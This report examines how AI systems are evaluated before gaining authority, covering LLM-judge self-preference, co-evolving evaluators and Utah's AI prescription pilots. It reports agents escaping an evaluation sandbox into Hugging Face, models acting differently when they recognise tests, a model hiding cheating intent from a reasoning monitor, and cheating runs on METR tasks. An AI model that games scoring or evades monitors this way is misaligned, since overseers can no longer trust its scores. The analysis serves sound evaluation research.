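This comparison holds the answer fixed but doesn't establish which judges are right. A model might correctly identify merit in its own answer that the other seven miss. It might also have learned something false about a drug, included it in its answer and then approved that answer as a judge. Distinguishing these cases requires tasks with known correct answers.

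On tasks with verifiable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are right. But when strong models were wrong, they preferred their own answers more often than weaker models did, especially in mathematics and general knowledge. This matters when a judge's scores decide what an AI system may do, because the judge has to catch wrong answers.

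In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to check answers against criteria that a program can also check, such as whether a text contains no commas or a piece of code passes a given test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. On the coding tasks, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it was also the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. On the simpler instructions, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two judges.

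A judge that is accurate overall can therefore be a poor choice for a particular system. Suppose a refund agent gets 4 per cent of refunds wrong. A judge that misses 3 per cent of the agent's errors records an error rate of 3.9 per cent. If the judge runs on the same model as the agent and misses errors twenty times as often, it misses 60 per cent of them and records an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which is below the shop's limit of 2 per cent.

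### Favouritism or ignorance

A judge may also approve a wrong answer, whoever wrote it, because it can't solve the problem itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer, then replaced that answer with a similarly inferior one from another model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two likelihoods as self-preference.

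The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using nine datasets and 16 models. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

On a set of open-ended requests, the favouritism that remained after the correction grew with the size of the Qwen 2.5 judge. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer showed none. It was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion model and 11.9 for the 32-billion model. The two largest judges voted for their own inferior answers less often than the small ones did, but the fact that the answers were their own explained more of those votes.

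Guessing can't explain the medical result either. A judge that ranked answers at random would give its own answer an average rank of 4.5, so eight such judges would show an average bias of zero.

A judge may approve a wrong refund because it is biased or because it doesn't know enough to catch the mistake. Using a judge from another model family can remove the bias, but fixing the lack of knowledge requires a judge that could have handled the refund correctly itself.

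### Related models, and models that learn from each other

A judge can also favour other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of openly available models, all older than those in the medical study. Each judge compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and no judge saw its own output. The table shows how often judges preferred each family's answers, counting a tie as half. The last column is calculated from the other figures in the study.

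| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference | What the usual method would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The usual way to measure a judge's favouritism is to compare its support for its own model family with its support for other families, but this doesn't separate favouritism from answer quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so its judge appears very biased, while Yi's were the weakest, so its judge appears fair. Comparing different judges on the same answers shows that the Yi and Qwen judges gave their own families about the same advantage. A vendor could therefore make a biased judge look impartial under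 the usual method by entering a weak model.

AI judges may prefer answers from related models because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned each word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned to those in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61 per cent, but the researchers don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

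A larger fault was that these judges picked a different winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Their combined verdict matched the consensus of two human raters only 57.1 per cent of the time. Showing each pair in both orders stops a judge's preference for the first answer from favouring either side, but it can't make a weak judge accurate.

Some AI judges favour their own answers, while others favour answers from other models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other AI judges had scored as nearly equal. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer, whichever order the pair was shown in, 74.1 per cent of the time. When neither answer was its own, it chose a designated answer 43.4 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet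 4.5 were 19.3 and 42.2 per cent. Eight of the models clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured the other answer and three showed no clear bias. *UDA* (2025) found a similarly wide range of self-preference, from −38 to +90 per cent, on another set of questions.

In tests by Pombal and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. So a bias measured on household advice doesn't predict a bias on code. The two studies also use different standards, since Yang and colleagues rely on other AI judges to decide which answers are equal. A shop should test a judge on the shop's own refunds, including some that the agent got wrong.

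A judge may also have a hidden relationship to the system it scores. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favours a model trained on data from the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that this is common and harder to detect than a judge's preference for its own output, partly because companies often don't disclose their training data. An agent and a judge from different companies may therefore be related without anyone but the vendor knowing.

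### An evaluator that improves with the system

In some research systems, the evaluator changes along with the system it scores. A self-improving agent edits its own code, takes a test and keeps the versions that do best. It tends to stop improving once the test no longer separates good versions from better ones. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Cambridge and other institutions, describes a program in which the evaluator improves as well. The program keeps a growing collection of workspaces, each containing agents that do a task, such as coding; an evaluator for that task, such as a code reviewer; and an editing agent that can rewrite all of them.

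The program runs in periods called epochs. In each epoch, it freezes one evaluator and uses it to score all the agents. The editing agents produce challengers to this evaluator, which the program tests on a reference set, such as papers already known to have been accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if a cautious estimate of the challenger's accuracy is higher than the current one's.

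If an evaluator has judged S cases correctly and F wrongly, the cautious estimate of its accuracy is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the accuracies consistent with those results. An incumbent with 80 correct out of 100 gets about 73 per cent. A challenger with 9 out of 10 gets only 64 per cent and loses, while one with 90 out of 100 gets about 84 per cent and wins. This guards against a short lucky run. But the program picks the highest of many estimates from the same reference set, so the winner's estimate can still be too high, as the best of 27 leaderboard scores was.

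After an evaluator is replaced, the program erases every score that depended on the old one. To limit rescoring, it rescores saved work only when the search returns to that work. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement.

If an agent's permission depends on its last 50 scores, a shop that replaces a lenient AI judge could leave the agent with that permission for weeks because of the old judge's scores. The shop can avoid this by having the new judge rescore the saved transcripts before relying on the record.

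The results on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, are promising but based on a small test. The coder that improved alongside a reviewer passed 23 of the 28 final test tasks (82.1 per cent), while a coder developed with a fixed evaluator passed 21 (75.0 per cent).

No test can settle which papers are good. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers by the best co-evolved writer and 21.8 per cent of those by the writer developed with a fixed reviewer. One of the four reviewers came from the new program itself; without it, the acceptance rates were 43.7 and 25.7 per cent. But the writers and all four reviewers ran on the same underlying model, GPT-5.5, so the panel might share the writers' blind spots.

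### Reviewers that accept AI-written papers more readily

The reviewer from the older method, which used a fixed evaluator, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues' reported acceptance rates imply that it accepted about 45 per cent of human papers, 64 per cent of papers by the older AI writer and 86 per cent of papers by the best new AI writer.

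They corrected this by collecting the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 32 per cent of human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of AI-written ones. Half of the papers with known decisions had been accepted, but this reviewer accepted far fewer. Its accuracy on those papers was 80 per cent, lower than the lenient reviewer's.

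Equal acceptance rates would be the right goal only if the two groups of papers were equally good. No human reviewer saw the AI-written papers, so nobody knows how many deserved acceptance. The older reviewer's leniency may have been partly justified, or the new reviewer may still be too generous. A shop that adjusted its judge until AI and human employees had the same error rate would be making the same assumption. It should first have people check a random sample of each group's work.

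### When an edit changes both coder and reviewer

In a run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, 90 per cent of the accepted code edits changed machinery that the coder and its reviewer shared, compared with 83 per cent on DeepSWE. In a plain-language account of the project, Iacob and colleagues present this as an advantage because one good edit tends to improve both the coder and the reviewer.

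An edit to code that the coder and reviewer share can also make the reviewer a less independent check. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of some kind of fault, and the correlation between their misses is 0.2. Then 2.8 per cent of these faults get past both, by the formula for shared errors given earlier. If the edit cuts each miss rate to 7 per cent but raises the correlation to 0.6, the share that gets past both rises to 4.4 per cent, even though each program has improved.

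The design has some protection against this. The editing agent can't change the program that runs the scoring, and executable tests still check the coder's work. Every new reviewer must also perform well on the reference set. On DeepSWE, however, that set contains code by Claude and GPT-5.6 models, while the coder under development runs on GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer could do well on the set and still miss the mistakes this coder tends to make. The program partly addresses this by also testing later reviewers on code that earlier reviewers accepted.

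The reported figures don't track the share of the coder's faults that its reviewer misses over time, which would settle the question. Coding tests make it possible to measure this. If the reviewer becomes more accurate on the reference set but catches a smaller share of the coder's faults, the reviewer and coder are becoming more alike.

Other systems use the same approach. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which evaluation metrics develop alongside an agent's skills, because many real tasks start without a reliable metric. Neither project is a system for granting permissions, but a vendor could use such a method to produce both the agent and the evidence for its promotion. The operator would then need a reference set that the vendor's program had never used.

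### Anthropic's index of its own research

Anthropic publishes an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. It disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

Anthropic is the vendor, operator and evaluator, and its models also supply the scores. It isn't obvious which way any error would go. A Claude judge might exaggerate Claude's contribution, or underrate it, as the equal-quality comparisons would suggest for an older version. Anthropic might want a high number to impress customers or a low one to reassure regulators.

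The trend would be more informative than the level if the same model had rated both months with the same instructions. Otherwise, part of the rise could come from a change of rater, and the newer rater should score February's work again. An outside evaluator could test the index by having people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings.

### How a rule about cheating can decide the result

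METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

A gate with a 24-hour threshold might either give more capable systems wider permissions or require stronger safeguards for them.

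| Estimate | A gate that widens permissions above 24 hours | A gate that requires safeguards above 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Refuses | Requires nothing more |
| 71 hours | Promotes | Requires safeguards |
| More than 270 hours | Promotes | Requires safeguards |

The best way to count cheating depends on the purpose of the gate. A gate that decides whether a model can be trusted to do a task alone should treat a cheating run as a failure, because the run hasn't shown that the model can be trusted. If a gate meant to catch dangerous ability treats every cheating run as a failure, a model that cheats often may look too weak to need safeguards, although the cheating may itself have taken skill.

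A vendor that could choose the rule after seeing the results would choose the low estimate for the second gate and a high one for the first. Whoever sets the gate should therefore fix the rule beforehand and have cheating reported separately, with its own limit. A threshold of 24 hours would also be hard to apply, because METR had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The two higher estimates show that the result depends on the rule, but they don't show how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete.

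### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The evaluation was supposed to keep the agents isolated. METR, one of the outside organisations that examined the incident, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

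An agent that uses a stolen answer key can leave traces, such as correct answers without any working. An agent that uses knowledge of the scoring rule is harder to spot, because it can produce work that looks legitimate and satisfies the rule without doing what the evaluator wanted. The result isn't valid evidence for promoting the agent, even if every recorded score follows the rule.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The first public warning therefore came from the victim, not the evaluator. A gate needs a way for outsiders to report harm, and should suspend a pending promotion while someone investigates.

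### Behaving differently in a test

A system that can tell when it is being tested can affect its score without breaking into anything. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. Earlier that year, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one test and one example of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

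Companies have since replaced both of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates. The figures also measure different things. The 13 per cent is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may not behave any differently.

When an AI system behaves differently because it recognises a test, even a strict test can fail. For example, a refund agent might get 5 per cent of refunds wrong in ordinary work but only 0.5 per cent when it recognises a test, and the shop might require 149 test cases without an error.

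| Share of test cases the agent recognises | Error rate in the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.05% |
| Half | 2.75% | 1.6% |
| All | 0.5% | 47% |

The shop designed this test to pass an unfit agent no more than 5 per cent of the time, but one that recognises every test case passes nearly half the time. Adding more cases of the same kind would only measure its test behaviour more precisely. A result obtained before deployment should therefore justify only limited permission at first. The shop can then use payment records and calls to customers to measure the agent's error rate on ordinary refunds and compare it with the rate in the test.

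### Choosing judges from other families

Pombal and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the judges' bias towards their own output but didn't remove it. The vote was at least as accurate as each judge alone. The quality of the judges mattered more than the diversity of their families. This fits Sion and April's experiment, in which a verifier from another provider caught fewer faults than one using the builder's own model.

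The operator can go further and exclude judges from the judged system's own family. In the figures from Awuni and colleagues, a panel of all four judges would support Yi's answers 44.0 per cent of the time, and the three unrelated judges 42.1 per cent. Averaging across all four reduces Yi's advantage from 7.6 to 1.9 points, while excluding the related judge removes it. Changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5 per cent of the outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

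How the operator puts the question to a judge also matters. Yang and colleagues had biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average without retraining the models. Criteria that penalise a fault, such as a rule against promising forbidden refunds in the shop, need particular care, because Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on these than on criteria that reward a good feature.

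None of this helps much if all the judges learned from similar data and so make the same mistakes.

### Recording outcomes where the system can't reach them

A program or a payment ledger can establish some results without relying on a judge's opinion. The researchers found the twentyfold ratio for GPT-5 only because they ran the code. Similarly, a shop can compare each refund with the bank's record, which neither the agent nor its judge can alter.

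This covers only part of the work. The ledger records that $40 went to a customer, but not whether the kettle was broken or whether the agent paid a doubtful claim to avoid a complaint. In the Hugging Face incident, the isolation meant to keep agents away from outside systems failed. An operator should therefore have someone test the separation between the agent and the record, and keep a copy of the record under another organisation's control.

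### Keeping signals out of training

An evaluator loses a source of evidence if training teaches the system to make that evidence look good. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes find signs of cheating there. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

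OpenAI says it hides a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work in training, so that the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks acceptable. The experiment supports this practice, but outsiders have to trust the company to follow it consistently. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answers could change how it reasons.

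If the vendor trains the agent on its corrected refunds, the shop can apply the same principle to its own checks by withholding both the second evaluator's scores and the cases used for seeded checks. The agent then can't learn from the errors those checks find, but the shop could release old cases for training once it has replaced them.

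## Public programmes that widen an AI system's authority in steps

Utah and California both require approval by law before an AI system gains more authority, Utah for renewing prescriptions and California for driverless cars. In each state a public authority makes that decision, while the company supplies most of the evidence.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic is a US company whose AI system answers health questions and connects patients with doctors. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the system as the first AI in the country legally allowed to take part in decisions on prescription renewals. Utah normally reserves those decisions for licensed professionals, but a state office created in 2024 can temporarily suspend a rule for one company. Doctronic's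 terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is still titled a draft.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue blood tests. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose.

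The original drug list has 192 entries, including contraceptives, several blood thinners, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It also includes melatonin and vitamin E, but no controlled substances.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with physicians; technical success |
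| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month, afterwards | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement lists these measures but sets no passing thresholds for them. It doesn't state how often the AI system must agree with physicians to leave Phase 1, or how many serious mistakes would keep it there. As written, the agreement bases the move from one phase to the next on the number of cases.

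Two of the measures, approval rate and patient satisfaction, could also reward approving unsuitable renewals. Approving any renewal raises the approval rate, and a patient who gets the drug they asked for will probably be satisfied even if they should not be taking it.

The agreement also provides for regular updates to the system, but has no rule for restarting the patient count after an update. The 250 patients could therefore include some who used an early version and others who used a quite different one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related worry from Michelle Mello of Stanford University that, once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start.

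### What the number 250 counts

Accounts of the first phase differ because the rule has changed and because some use different units. The signed agreement measures the phase in patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relying on a January Politico report, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the original condition as 250 filled prescriptions in total and notes that the state has since replaced it. Each medication group now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

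The new rule is much stricter. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are also the medication groups, the system needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before all nine can leave Phase 1.

It also stops a good record on easy drugs from qualifying the system to handle hard ones. Suppose 10 of the first 250 prescriptions were for blood thinners and the system handled all 250 correctly. By the earlier formula for clean records, the whole set would rule out an error rate above 1.2 per cent, but the ten blood-thinner cases would rule out only rates above 26 per cent. Under the original count, the system could have moved to Phase 2 for blood thinners as well as the other drugs.

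Some of this problem remains within each group. Apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, is in the same class as aspirin, so aspirin renewals could make up most of the 250. The state could prevent this by setting a minimum number of renewals for each of the riskier drugs.

Even if the system handled 250 apixaban cases without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. That may be tolerable for a missing form, but not for a dangerous interaction. Another 1,000 cases without an error in Phase 2 would, taken alone, lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent, but by then patients would be receiving the drugs before anyone had reviewed the decision.

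### The five-month results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent. They judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious. The next table applies those percentages to 1,000 requests.

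| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 193 | 87 (overcautious) | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The physicians therefore agreed with the AI's choice in about 85 per cent of all cases. Of the two kinds of disagreement, an unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time and delays the patient, while a renewal that needed more information might be fine or might continue a drug the patient should have stopped.

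In Phase 1, a physician can ask for the missing information before the pharmacy receives the prescription. In Phase 2, all 65 of those patients could have their medicine before a physician looked at their cases. In Phase 3, a physician would look at a sample of 5 to 10 per cent, or three to seven of the 65 cases.

The 91 per cent agreement figure also depends on which cases the AI chooses to escalate. If it had passed half of the 65 doubtful cases to a physician, agreement on the rest would have been 95 per cent. Agreement is therefore informative only alongside the escalation rate. Passing on those cases would also have been safer for patients, and the state wrote in its data sheet that it wasn't rushing to reduce the AI's caution.

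The precision of these figures depends on the number of cases. If the 91 per cent came from 180 recommendations, for example, the plausible range would be about 86 to 94 per cent. A pass mark of 90 per cent would fall within that range, so nobody could tell from those cases whether the system met it.

### Who did the reviewing, and what they could see

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The company also recorded the cases, calculated the agreement rates and sent them to the state every month. The agreement requires excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, but the company draws the sample.

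This resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat, where the factory paid the auditor, except that these reviewers are part of the company's operation. A physician who approves renewals all day for Doctronic has some reason to be lenient. But the company also has a reason to want careful reviewers, since an injured patient could sue and a scandal could end the pilot. The published percentages can't show which pressure was stronger.

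In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful because if two physicians agree on only 91 per cent of renewals, even a perfect system can't be expected to agree with both more often than that. But the AI could match their rate of disagreement and still make worse mistakes. For example, two physicians might differ over whether a blood test from eight months ago is recent enough, while the AI might miss that the patient is pregnant.

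A physician's agreement with the AI also depends on the information the AI gathered, because the reviewers used it to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI didn't ask about a recent hospital stay and the patient didn't mention it, the physician might have approved the renewal without knowing about the stay, just as the AI did.

In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) described what such a record can leave out. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. A full health record may also show falling kidney function, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a prescribed drug. The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in the long-term care of chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

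The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or arrange a video visit before any renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and note why they refused. Its main argument was that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without studying each patient's tests, and pharmacists in most states can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude many of the people who would benefit most.

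This is a reasonable argument for allowing the renewals, but it weakens the case for using agreement as the measure. If the AI and the physician usually lack the same facts, their agreement is weak evidence that the patient was safe. The state could test how much this matters by giving a second physician the full records, but not the AI's recommendation, for a random sample of cases.

Agreement is even weaker evidence of whether patients do better. A renewal may prevent a dangerous gap in treatment, or it may replace the appointment at which a doctor would have noticed a new problem. Finding out which happened requires following patients after the renewal, ideally alongside similar patients who renewed in the usual way. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it didn't yet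 have robust evidence of benefit because most outcome measures were planned for later phases. The decision to leave Phase 1 will therefore come before most of the evidence about outcomes.

According to the same report, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company graded the cases itself, and harm from a 90-day renewal could appear weeks later at a hospital unaware of the pilot.

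People outside Doctronic have some ways to report problems. The company has to tell patients how to complain directly to the state. It must also label AI renewals so that pharmacists can recognise them and refer any that worry them to one of Doctronic's physicians, though this means the company still controls that part of the record. An outside team also tested the system by attacking it and found potential vulnerabilities, which the office judged unlikely to harm typical users.

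### The dispute over supervision

The sharpest criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, since someone has to check the dose, side effects and interactions and consider whether the drug is still the right one. It recommended suspending the programme immediately while the parties discussed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

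The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. They said they would require consistent safety in Phase 1 before starting Phase 2, and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also offered to review the data with the board.

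The state's argument is stronger for Phase 1. As long as a physician has to approve each renewal, suspending the programme would remove little risk beyond what ordinary telemedicine already carries. The board's objection applies more to Phase 2, and the reply didn't specify what agreement rate or how many errors would count as consistent safety.

Officials also rejected the board's suggestion that financial motives had overridden patient safety, replying that the state has no interest in any company's profits. That addresses financial dependence on the state's side, but the office's FAQ lists both protecting the public and fostering innovation among its objectives, and these can conflict. A public failure would also embarrass officials who had announced the project as groundbreaking. Both are reasons to have someone else check the evidence, though neither shows that officials would misread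 it.

Mello had made that point a month earlier in a JAMA Health Forum commentary. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises the commentary as saying that there was little evidence of how the system performed before launch, and no plan for an independent evaluation afterwards or for publishing the company's own. But the state had promised at launch to share its findings, and it published the five-month results two months after the commentary. The concern about independence was better founded. The State of Utah later told the board that an independent third-party evaluation had begun, and it listed outside validation of Doctronic's data among its improvements.

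How much that validation adds depends on its scope. An outsider who recalculates the agreement rate from Doctronic's spreadsheet can find arithmetic errors. They would have to review patients' cases again to find a physician who approves everything, and they would need a list of renewals that didn't come from Doctronic to find missing cases.

Doctronic bases its case on access and earlier tests. Its proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that people who run out of medicine get sicker. In a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video, its AI chose the same treatment plan as the clinician 99.2 per cent of the time. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* also presents this result to patients. But both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and it tested a different task. Urgent care often involves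 a sore throat or a rash, while a renewal can depend on how a patient's kidneys have changed over a year. The agreement rate also depends heavily on what is compared, since the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 per cent of cases in the same study.

Liability is also disputed. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering its AI. But the state office found in its May memo that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited many claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the denial and not applying the limit to renewals in the pilot. These terms affect the evidence as well as the patients, because someone who can sue has a reason to gather medical records that Doctronic would never have seen.

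### What has changed since the launch

The state has dropped two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches). According to the May memo, the concern about flecainide came from public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards, so this correction came from people who read the list and knew the drug, not from the agreement rate.

The memo also proposed stricter conditions for drugs that stayed on the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results on file, as would patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. Elsewhere, the memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the proposed laboratory requirement,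 and suggests that the original list was less cautious than the state believed.

Doctronic was still in the first phase in October 2026. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, confirms that a doctor had to approve every recommendation before it reached a pharmacy. The agreement's 12-month term also ended that month, and the office's FAQ describes any continuation as a new decision rather than an automatic renewal. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme and dropped the two drugs, but mentioned no change of phase. The gate has therefore not yet led to any promotion, so there is no evidence on how well its scores predict performance afterwards.

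### A numerical threshold for the next company

Utah's later agreements are more specific. Nolla Health's system prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, including first prescriptions. It can advance only if its prescriptions match the reviewing physician's decision at least 95 per cent of the time and it misses no "hard stops", meaning patients it should have sent straight to a physician. In the first phase, two physicians review each prescription. These terms come from a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

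The first phase covers 100 patients. If each receives one prescription, a system whose true agreement rate is 90 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement in that sample, while a system with a true rate of 96 per cent has a 79 per cent chance. The agreement test screens out weak systems fairly well, provided that physicians are consistent with each other. If two dermatologists would agree on only 90 per cent of acne prescriptions, a very good system could repeatedly fail the test.

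The rule on hard stops may be the weaker of the two, although it sounds stricter. If 5 of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, a system that misses a fifth of such patients would still have a 33 per cent chance of catching all five. The state could test this directly with seeded checks, by sending the system invented patients who must not receive the drug, such as someone who is pregnant. Fifty of these would test the hard stops far better than a hundred ordinary patients.

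Nolla has also reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in earlier real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The 95 per cent pass mark is just below the company's own result, possibly by coincidence, since 95 is a common round number. The state lets applicants propose benchmarks, subject to approval by the office and the licensing agency, so it would help to publish who proposed this one and what evidence they had seen.

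Accounts of Nolla's second phase differ, as they did for Doctronic. ASCO AI in Oncology describes 500 patients with daily reviews after the event, while HealthDay describes 400 with weekly reviews. In both accounts, physicians eventually check only a sample, which is at least 10 per cent each month according to HealthDay. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were dangerous, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of the five.

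The most promising changes are that Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The company can't pick that physician for being agreeable, which removes one of the problems in the Doctronic pilot. How much independence this adds will depend partly on who pays the physician and whether they can look beyond the records Nolla provides.

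### California's permits for driverless cars

California has run a staged system for longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for self-driving cars. Since 2014, companies have been able to apply to test the cars with a trained driver at the wheel. In 2018 the DMV added a permit for testing without a driver and another for deployment, which means making the cars available for public use. Carrying passengers requires separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has stages of its own.

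Under the 2018 rules, a company seeking the next permit made the first judgement on whether its own evidence was sufficient. It didn't have to meet a set crash rate. To test without a driver, it had to certify that it had tested the cars under controlled conditions resembling the places and weather in which they would run, and had reasonably concluded that they were safe. To deploy them, it had to describe its testing and certify that it was satisfied with the results. The DMV could ask questions, attach conditions or refuse.

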